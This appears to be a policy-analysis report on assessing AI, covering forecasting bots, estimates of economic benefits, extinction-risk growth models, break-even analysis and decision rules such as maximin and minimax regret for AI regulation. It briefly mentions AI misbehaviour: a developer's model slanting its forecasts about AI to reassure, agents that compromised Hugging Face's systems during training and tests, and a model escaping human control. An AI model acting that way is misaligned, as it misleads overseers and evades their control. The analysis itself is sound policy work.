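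For an assessment, the main benefit of a forecasting bot would be the number of questions it could answer. A panel of experts might answer 20 a year, while a bot could answer 2,000 a week. The organisers could see which forecasts moved after a new model came out or a serious incident occurred. They could also ask the same question in ten different wordings to check quickly whether the wording affected the answer. A bot would be especially useful between annual reports.

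The dangers grow if bots replace people instead of supplementing them. Ten bots built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten experts. Bots also trade on prediction markets, and if most traders were bots that copied the current price, the price would stop reflecting anyone's research. Nobody might notice until it was badly wrong. The bot tournaments also test forecasts over weeks or months, so, like the human tournaments, they don't show how accurate long-range forecasts are.

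Using AI models to forecast AI raises another problem, because the companies under assessment train the models. A developer could, deliberately or by accident, make its model's forecasts about AI more reassuring, and a small change would be hard to detect on questions that take decades to settle.

Assessors should still use bots, with some precautions. They can withhold market prices and the human panel's estimates until the bots have answered, use models from several developers, and publish the bots' forecasts separately from the experts'. They should also score questions about AI separately, since a bot that predicts interest rates very well may be no better at predicting the next AI model than the experts were in 2022.

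## Estimating uncertain benefits and setting them against risks

A minister deciding whether to restrict an AI system needs to weigh the harm the restriction might prevent against the benefits that would be lost. Officials often judge the two by different standards. Some demand proof of a danger but accept a consultancy's growth forecast without question. Others count every conceivable harm but only the benefits that somebody has already measured.

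### Measured, projected and speculative benefits

The benefits of AI that governments cite most often are economic growth, better medicine, scientific discoveries and improved public services. An assessor can sort the claimed gains in each area into those that researchers have observed, those that follow from a model with stated assumptions, and those that depend on effects nobody has yet seen.

| Benefit | Measured | Projected | Speculative |
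|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Productivity gains of 15–30% in most workplace experiments | American growth of 2.5% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
| Medicine | AI-assisted screening of 600,000 people in India for eye disease | The same results in countries with fewer clinics | Cures that halve death rates |
| Science | Predicted structures for 200 million proteins | New drugs that reach patients sooner | Research that keeps speeding itself up |
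| Public services | Better diets in 12 countries where early warnings triggered aid | Fewer food crises as more governments use such warnings | An excellent personal tutor for every child |

Even the measured benefits need the scrutiny that assessors give to harms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the Indian screening, together with an existing care network, saved thousands of patients from blindness. Unlike the number screened, which is a count, the number saved depends on how many patients would have been diagnosed anyway. The better diets are even harder to attribute to AI, because the early warnings often led to cash or food aid.

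Summaries can exaggerate benefits as well as harms. According to the panel's executive summary, automated laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. In the body of the report, the panel says that they produced ten times as much data, which may not lead to ten times as many useful materials.

Some benefits are impossible to price. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Assessors should list a result like this without inventing a dollar value for it.

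### From faster tasks to a larger economy

Bengio and colleagues report that controlled studies found productivity gains of 20–60% on particular tasks, somewhat larger than the gains found in workplaces. The UN panel concluded that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether such gains will raise productivity across an economy.

Productivity gains on a single task may add little to a worker's total output, because most jobs combine many tasks. If a lawyer spends a fifth of the week drafting contracts and AI makes her 30% more productive at it, she saves less than 5% of the week. Somebody also has to check the AI's work, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies as the true limit on growth. If a person needs ten minutes to check work that used to take an hour, their output can rise at most sixfold, however fast the AI becomes.

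Growth forecasts differ enormously. The lowest the UN panel cites is a gain of under 1% over ten years in total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Others expect output to be 5–7% higher. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts a productivity gain of about 20%, using a simple formula:

share of tasks affected × gain per task × labour's share of costs = 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

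If AI instead affected 5% of tasks, with a gain of 25% on each, the same formula would give 0.7%. A pessimist would assume roughly these figures. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate was modest because he thought companies could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and because most measured savings came from tasks that are easy for AI.

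The 20% forecast also seems to contain a mistake. The method requires the share of costs that AI saves, which can't exceed 100%. If workers become 175% more productive at a task, they do it 2.75 times as fast and its labour cost falls by 64%. With 64% in the formula, total costs fall by about 7%, which would raise output by about 8% if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Businesses would probably do more of the cheaper tasks, which would raise output somewhat further.

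*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, and found a median forecast of 2.5% yearly growth in American output. Government agencies and private forecasters usually forecast 2.0% over the medium term. The extra half point a year would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. Most of the disagreement was about how a given amount of progress would affect the economy, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would not remove it.

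The UN panel appears to misreport this survey. The panel's text gives AI's contribution to total factor productivity as roughly 1.2% a year, but its footnote gives 1.2% as total productivity growth. That total would include growth that would have happened without AI.

### What the American figures show so far

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate AI's effect on the American economy by the third quarter of 2026 (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He found that building data centres had raised output by only about 0.3%. Spending on them had risen by 1.3% of output above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The related rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

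These figures measure the effect of spending, so an equally large boom in building something useless, with as many imported parts, would have a similar short-term effect. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.6% is therefore not evidence for or against any of the ten-year forecasts. It could also disappear, since in the model a collapse in AI investment and share prices would take about half a point off growth the following year.

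Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?") (冯, July 2026) reports Furman's view that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and that yearly productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that there had been no AI miracle and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI. By contrast, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that companies are already seeing the gains.

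Weak figures today don't rule out large gains later. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. But anyone who uses it to explain disappointing figures should say when they expect improvement, since otherwise no result could count against the forecast.

### What a rule changes

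Most rules only delay a benefit of AI or make it more expensive, but opponents of a rule sometimes count the whole value of AI as the rule's cost. Suppose a system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 4%, those benefits are worth $250 billion today, but a one-year delay would lose only about $10 billion. If the benefits grew by 2% a year and the delay left the country permanently a year behind, the loss would be about $19 billion.

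Some rules do destroy a benefit. A developer may decide that complying with a small country's law isn't worth the trouble, or investors may abandon a product because they fear lawsuits. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

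Supporters of a rule can make a similar mistake by counting the prevention of the whole catastrophe as its benefit. If a licensing system for powerful models reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.8%, its benefit is the reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The reduction will be smaller if some developers move to a country that doesn't require licences.

### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows the probability of a harm, an assessor can work out how much a rule would have to reduce it to be worth the cost:

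required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule / loss if the harm occurs

A rule that costs $2 billion a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points. At $10 million per life, a typical figure in the United States, a $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

| Loss if the harm occurs | Reduction a $2 billion rule must achieve |
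|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |

This can settle some arguments. If everyone agrees that the yearly probability of the trillion-dollar harm is below 0.1%, the rule can't pay for itself by preventing that harm, because it can't remove more risk than there is. If one expert says 0.4% and another says 4%, the rule has to remove half the risk to pay for itself under the first estimate, but only a twentieth under the second. Both experts may support the rule if they agree it would prevent most such disasters.

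Break-even analysis doesn't show whether the rule would achieve the reduction. Counting disasters after the rule takes effect would hardly help, because cutting the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points prevents an average of only one-tenth of a disaster over 50 years. Any estimate of the reduction therefore has to come from evidence about the rule itself, such as how often its required tests catch a dangerous model.

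The answer also depends on counting all the costs. If the $2 billion covers only paperwork and testing, and the rule also causes the one-year delay described above, the delay adds about $1 billion a year when spread over a decade and raises the required reduction to 0.3 percentage points. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to the average loss. A government may reasonably pay more than that to avoid ruin, depending on its decision rule.

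### Jones on growth and extinction

It is harder to compare faster growth with a risk to everyone's life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does so by asking how much people gain from extra consumption. In the first of two models by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g but carries a risk δ of human extinction:

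consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Another year is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and considers two yearly risks, which he describes as "completely made up". If the risk is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should run the AI. If it is 2%, the left side is 12% and society should never switch it on.

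As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop the AI when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

| Welfare gained from each doubling of consumption | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
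| Half as much as from the previous doubling | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as from the previous doubling | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first row implies that people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Jones rejects the assumption behind this row because it also implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. In the other two rows, consumption alone can make life only so good, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk.

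In the second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Welfare gained from each doubling | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
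| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the last two rows, longer lives make a much bigger difference than greater wealth. As people get richer, they soon have most of what they want to buy, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. A person who might live 200 years instead of 100 can therefore rationally accept a considerable risk of dying now.

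The results depend heavily on speculative benefits. In the middle row, replacing 10% growth with the 2.5% from the survey of economists and others reduces the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 0.8%. Nobody has shown that AI would halve death rates, and without that assumption, the figures near 30% fall to between 5% and 7%. Under the model, someone who accepts a 20% chance of extinction must be assuming either much longer lives or an unusually high value for extra wealth, but a minister can't use the model to determine whether AI is worth the risk.

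Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future lives, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, total welfare and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. For instance, a population could be rich and long-lived but have no say in how it is governed.

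### How fast to adopt

In Jones's models, the choice is between using AI now and never using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them can't switch back.

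In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times each sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

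A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

In this model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

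Several assumptions make the recommended pace slow. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little to gain from it at first. The equations imply that no sector should adopt the faster-growing technology for about nine years, or the slower-growing one for about 18. But AI already does some tasks better than the alternatives, and if its initial advantage were large enough, the safest sectors would adopt it immediately. Another assumption is that the damage lasts forever in sectors that can't switch back, which seems too pessimistic for most uses of AI. A school might struggle to get rid of chatbots but could probably limit the harm within a few years.

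If the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, the result about faster growth also reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread more quickly. A government therefore needs to estimate the size of the damage before it uses the model to justify slowing a very capable system.

The policy advice depends less on these numbers. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt new technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the ideal remedy is a different tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm to everyone else. A simpler rule is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait. For example, a government could allow AI in marketing immediately but require several years of evidence before a power grid depends on it.

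### Learning by waiting or by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans argues that people discover many harms only by using AI, so adopting it slowly also delays learning about those harms.

A simple version of Gans's model has two equally important periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a one-in-three chance that it also causes damage of 3. In the first period, the expected benefit and damage cancel out. But using AI everywhere would also reveal whether it was harmful. If people could then stop using it, they would gain from the second period if it turned out to be safe, so they should adopt it everywhere at once.

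If AI use couldn't be stopped, adopting it everywhere from the start would bring no expected gain over the two periods. The best plan, better than both full adoption and waiting, would be to adopt AI in half of the economy, watch for damage and expand only if none appeared. This resembles a large pilot study.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that the case for a pause depends on whether researchers can learn about the harms during it. This is easier for some harms than for others. The agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems did so during internal training and tests, so researchers could study that danger without a public release. Chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts are harder to study in advance, because the harm can develop over months of private conversation with a vulnerable person.

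In another paper, Gans finds that when harms emerge through use, making companies pay for them afterwards often works better than restricting companies in advance. This is persuasive for ordinary harms, but no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and a court can't compensate anyone for extinction.

### When delay costs lives

If a medical AI would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would result in about 10,000 preventable deaths. Those deaths matter as much as deaths from an accident, even though nobody can identify the victims. A regulator may neglect them because newspapers report when a bad system kills patients but rarely mention the patients a good system would have saved.

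A government can end a delay, but nobody can recall published model weights or reverse an extinction. This is the usual argument for delay, and it is strongest when a disaster would also remove the chance to correct the mistake. But the deaths of patients during a delay are irreversible too. If people could recover from the disaster, the comparison depends mostly on how many deaths to expect from each choice. Delaying the medical system for a year would be worthwhile if it reduced by more than 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people.

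Jones's second model can also be used to evaluate a delay, although Jones did not use it this way. Under the assumptions in the middle row of the table (10% growth and half the deaths), and with a 10% risk of extinction from adopting AI today, a one-year wait would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk to about 9.5%, and a ten-year wait if it reduced the risk to about 5%. A pause would therefore be worthwhile if researchers used it to solve even a small part of the safety problem, but not if they learned nothing.

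Such calculations are easy to get wrong. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay that adds pauses to Jones's model, now includes a correction. Its original code produced solutions that were not the best available, and in the corrected version pausing is optimal in some cases. A government that relies on such a model should pay someone to rebuild it independently.

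A government can often reduce the risks of AI without giving up its medical benefits. The UN panel found that AI built for a single task, such as reading scans, fits within existing medical regulation. Many of the measured health benefits come from such systems, while the risk of losing control of AI comes mainly from the most capable general-purpose models. A rule that covers only those models need not delay an eye-screening programme, though it could delay drug research that depends on them.

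Governments can also pay for safety research without delaying AI development. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses American spending during the Covid-19 pandemic as a yardstick. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Few people could pay that much, so the value of a life estimated from small everyday risks becomes unreliable for risks this large. But even a tenth of that amount would justify a lot of research.

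### Who gains and who loses

Average gains can hide large losses for some people. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes survey forecasts for the United States in 2050 if AI progresses extremely fast. In that scenario, the economy grows by 3.5% a year, but about 10 million jobs disappear and the richest tenth of the population owns 80% of the wealth. A cost-benefit analysis that only adds up dollars would count this as a clear success despite the job losses and the concentration of wealth.

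Assessors can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person, and they should make the same assumption about the value of extra consumption as they do when weighing extinction. In the middle rows of Jones's tables, which can be used to argue for caution about extinction, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption. By that assumption, a policy that takes $100 from a person living on $4,000 a year does more harm than it does good by giving $1,000 to a person living on $40,000.

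The differences between countries are larger still. A quarter of the world's population is offline, and AI often works badly in less widely used languages. The UN panel cites a machine translation in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An AI health tool with measured benefits in English may therefore be dangerous in other languages. Poor countries also have fewer resources to deal with AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks, so the harms may reach them before the benefits do.

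However, people in poor countries may have good reasons to want faster progress. In Jones's first model, the average American should refuse AI if the yearly risk of extinction is 2%. Under the assumption in the middle row, someone who consumes half as much should accept it, because extra income is worth more to them. This holds only if AI raises that person's own income by 10% a year. If most of the gains stay in the United States and China, people elsewhere would share the risk of extinction without the growth meant to justify it. An international assessment should therefore report benefits and risks by region, even when the regional figures are rough.

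Generations have different interests too. An 80-year-old with cancer may lose everything from a ten-year delay, while a child has much more to lose from a disaster in 2060. The discount rate largely determines how much weight an analysis gives to people not yet born. A loss of $1 trillion in 2100 is worth about $55 billion today at 4%, and about $480 billion at 1%.

A lower discount rate can justify either more caution or less. In the middle row of Jones's second model, with infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves death rates. The increase is largely because fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later generation, and the model counts the welfare of all the extra people. Someone who doesn't think that creating more people makes the world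 better has no reason to accept the 91%. An assessment that uses such a model should state whether it counts those extra lives, and give the results with and without them.

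## Choosing between policies when probabilities are disputed

A minister may have good estimates of what each policy would do in each possible future, but no agreed probabilities for those futures. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the world or the value of the outcomes. The minister can still use a decision rule, a stated method for choosing between policies. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same figures, so it helps to know what each one leaves out.

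### Three policies in four futures

Suppose a government treats the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 as the possible futures and is considering three policies. It could wait. It could make developers disclose safety information now, while preparing stricter rules that take effect if an observable result fixed in advance (the trigger) occurs. Or it could require a licence for every powerful model now. The payoffs below are invented and are measured in points of net benefit to society.

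| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 9 | 5 | −60 |
| Disclosure now, stricter rules on a trigger | 8 | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| Licensing now | −8 | −6 | −2 | −5 |

Waiting works well if progress is slow, because nobody has to comply with needless rules, but it leads to disaster if progress accelerates. Licensing delays useful products however fast progress is, but it prevents most of the damage if progress accelerates.

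The government can first discard any policy that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Here it can't discard any, since each policy is the best in at least one future. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there are then reasonable ways to choose, but no single best one. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

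### Expected value and the worst case

To find a policy's expected value, the government multiplies each payoff by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If acceleration has probability p and the other three futures share the rest equally, the expected values are:

waiting = 8 − 68p

disclosure with a trigger = 7.33 − 17.33p

licensing = −5.33 + 0.33p

Waiting is best only if the probability of a threefold speed-up in AI progress is below about 1.3%, and licensing only if it is above about 72%. The superforecasters put it at 8% and the specialists at 20%, so both groups should choose the trigger policy. Before a ministry pays for another survey of experts, it should work out the probabilities at which its choice would change, because the disagreement may not affect that choice.

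A ministry with no probability estimates might treat the four scenarios as equally likely. The trigger policy again performs best, but the method is arbitrary because the probabilities depend on how the OECD divided the scenarios. If it had merged the two slowest, the probability assigned to acceleration would have risen from 25% to 33% without any new evidence.

Under maximin, the government ignores probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. The worst payoffs are −60 for waiting, −10 for the trigger policy and −8 for licensing, so it chooses licensing. Compared with the trigger policy, licensing has a worst-case payoff two points higher, but its payoff is 16 points lower if progress stalls, 14 lower if it slows and 8 lower if it continues. The government would make the same choice under maximin even if everyone agreed that acceleration had a one-in-a-million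 chance.

Maximin doesn't always favour intervention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might achieve nothing, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Under maximin, the lake's managers should do nothing. A government could use the same reasoning to reject a costly AI safety rule that might not work.

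### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff in some future and the best payoff available in that future. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| Disclosure now, stricter rules on a trigger | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
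| Licensing now | 18 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 18 |

The trigger policy performs best by a wide margin. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains why maximin and minimax regret often disagree. Maximin considers only the worst outcome, while minimax regret compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Licensing does poorly in the table because it gives up so much when progress is slow. For the lake, minimax regret favours treatment, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

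One weakness of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, nationalising every leading AI company, with payoffs of −40 in the first three futures and +20 if progress accelerates. Its largest regret is 50, so the government rejects it. But the best possible payoff under acceleration is now 20, which raises the largest regret to 30 for the trigger policy and 25 for licensing. Licensing therefore wins, although neither policy's payoffs have changed. A lobbyist could exploit this, so the government should settle the list of serious options before it calculates regrets.

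A government can sometimes reduce its largest regret by mixing policies. Manski describes a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better and gives each to some of the population, which limits the harm if either one proves worse. In the example, licensing AI in one-seventh of the economy and using the trigger policy elsewhere would cut the largest regret from 5 to about 4.3. This assumes damage is proportional to the share of the economy without licensing. That may be roughly true of bad advice from chatbots, but one model that escapes human control could do damage everywhere.

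### If the trigger fails

So far the trigger has always worked. In practice, the tests might miss the change, or ministers might hesitate when it comes. If the trigger fails with probability q, and failure is as bad as having waited, the policy's average payoff under acceleration becomes:

−10 × (1 − q) − 60 × q = −10 − 50q

The trigger policy's regret in that future is then 5 + 50q. This exceeds licensing's regret of 18 when q is above 0.26, so a government that minimises regret should prefer licensing if the trigger fails more than about a quarter of the time. The possibility of failure also lowers the trigger policy's expected value.

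| Chance that the trigger fails | Chances of acceleration for which the trigger policy has the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% to 72% |
| 10% | 1.5% to 56% |
| 26% | 1.8% to 41% |
| 50% | 2.6% to 30% |

Raising the chance of acceleration from 8% to 20% does not change the choice in any of these rows, but raising the trigger's failure rate from 20% to 30% changes it under minimax regret. If unrestrained acceleration caused a loss of 600 points instead of 60, licensing would beat the trigger policy under minimax regret once the trigger failed more than 2.2% of the time. A ministry with these payoffs would learn more from testing its trigger and studying the possible damage than from asking more forecasters about acceleration.

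The calculation is inconsistent because it uses a probability for the trigger's failure in a rule meant for people who don't have probabilities. If experts also dispute q, the government could list "accelerates and the trigger fails" as a fifth future. The trigger policy would then have a regret of 55, and licensing would have the lowest maximum regret however unlikely the failure was. So minimax regret can be as extreme as maximin when someone adds a bad enough future to the list.

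### Robustness across many futures

RAND's robust decision making uses computers to stress-test strategies over a huge number of plausible futures, rather than one short list, and find the conditions that matter for the choice (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). The aim is a policy that does reasonably well in whichever future occurs, even if it is the best in none of them. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on the transition of Eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies.

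In the example, the government could define "reasonable" as no more than 10 points worse than the best policy available. Disclosure with a reliable trigger meets this standard in all four futures, waiting in three and licensing in two. These counts can mislead, since waiting meets the standard more often than licensing but misses it by 45 points in the one future where it fails.

The analysts would then vary the inputs. If L is the loss from unrestrained acceleration, the trigger policy has a lower largest regret than licensing as long as:

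q × (L − 10) < 13

With a loss of 100, the trigger can fail up to 14% of the time, and with a loss of 200, up to about 7%. The policy is therefore vulnerable if the loss is very large and the trigger is unreliable, and the government can look for a cheap way to guard against that combination. Finding such weaknesses is probably the most useful part of the method, because it can lead to a better policy that was not on the original list.

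Disputes about probability remain, because someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Someone also has to decide how bad a result is acceptable. If the standard in the example were 20 points instead of 10, licensing would pass in every future. The method also can't test a policy against a future that nobody has imagined.

Climate researchers have used a similar approach. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) works out the best policy under each of many versions of a climate model, then tests that policy under all the others. The policy with the lowest maximum regret cuts emissions faster. The study also considers choosing the policy with the lowest average regret, but this reintroduces probabilities by effectively treating every version of the model as equally likely.

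### Weak and strong precaution

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle, but the forms differ a lot. Under the weak form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form, from the 1998 Wingspread Declaration by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

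The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the weak form of the precautionary principle sensible, even a truism, and useful against people who demand proof of harm before any regulation. But disclosure and licensing are both ways to act before harm is proven, so the weak form doesn't help a government choose between them.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that the precautionary principle already applies to the threat AI may pose to human survival. It quotes what small island states said in the climate negotiations of the 1990s: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The paper acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how far the principle extends beyond the environment. If its argument is correct, a state could not use a lack of proof to justify inaction, but the wording of the Rio Declaration would still let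 it reject a measure that costs too much.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". A regulator who took it literally would have to ban a new medical AI because it might harm patients, but would also be forbidden to delay it because patients might die without it. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they worry about hazards that come easily to mind. When he was writing, for example, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease.

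Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle does not require zero risk or ignore trade-offs, but makes companies research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. There is good reason to make AI developers supply this evidence, since they know most about their models. But a burden of proof is useful only once someone has decided how much proof is enough, and that decision must account for the people a delay would harm. With those additions, the strong principle is much closer to the cost-benefit analysis that Sunstein's criticism suggests.

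### When to plan for the worst case

Sunstein rejects strong precaution but defends maximin under limited conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he argues that maximin makes most sense when officials can't assign probabilities, one policy has a far worse worst case than the other, and avoiding that worst case doesn't mean giving up very large gains. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein builds on, also requires that the threat be realistic.

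Applying these conditions to the example gives a clear answer if the government compares the policies two at a time. Choosing the trigger policy over waiting improves the worst case from −60 to −10 and gives up at most 2 points, so maximin is reasonable. Choosing licensing over the trigger policy improves the worst case only from −10 to −8 and gives up to 16 points, so maximin is not reasonable there. A government that follows Sunstein should therefore choose the trigger policy, even though maximin alone would lead it to licensing.

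Sunstein also thinks officials rarely know nothing about the probabilities. They can often agree on a range, such as 1% to 5%. In the example, that range includes the 1.3% at which waiting and the trigger policy are equally good, so expected value doesn't quite settle the choice. But the trigger policy is only about 0.2 points worse at 1% and about 1.9 points better at 5%, so most ministers would find it easy to choose the trigger policy.

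In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which governments should use maximin. He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, and he is right that an unquantified risk can still justify a law. But as evidence of the danger, he cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent, and anyone who trusts that figure has a probability and can use expected value instead of maximin.

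Tokson also writes as if the choice were between regulating and waiting, but maximin can favour much more expensive regulation than he has in mind. His example of a good first step is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers. It is closer to the trigger policy than to licensing every powerful model.

### The value of waiting for information

Waiting can be sensible if the government will learn something before making an irreversible decision. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues keeping a choice open. Their standard case is a forest that a government could clear for farming. If it clears the forest now, it can't reverse the decision if it later learns that the forest was valuable.

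An open-weight model presents a similar choice. Suppose that publishing its weights would bring a benefit of 5 in the first year and 20 afterwards if the model is safe, but a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and a year of testing would reveal the answer. The two expected values are:

publish now = 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = 12.5

test for a year, then publish only if safe = 0.9 × 20 = 18

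Waiting is better by 5.5, even though it gives up the first year's benefits. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as:

expected value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice without learning

A government that waited a year and learned nothing would still publish, for an expected value of 8. The option value is therefore 18 − 8 = 10. The lost first-year benefits offset 4.5 of this. As Fisher shows, the option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. The option value also doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

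Waiting is worthwhile only if the testing is good enough. If the government learns nothing during the year, it loses the 4.5. If the tests pass every safe model but miss some dangerous ones, they have to catch at least 45% of the dangerous ones to justify the delay.

The case for waiting is weaker if the company can undo the release. Suppose it keeps the weights and sells access to the model, so it can withdraw a dangerous model after a year and lose only 10. If the benefits are the same, releasing the model immediately is worth 21.5, which is more than testing it for a year first. A government could therefore let a company sell access to a model while making it wait before publishing the weights.

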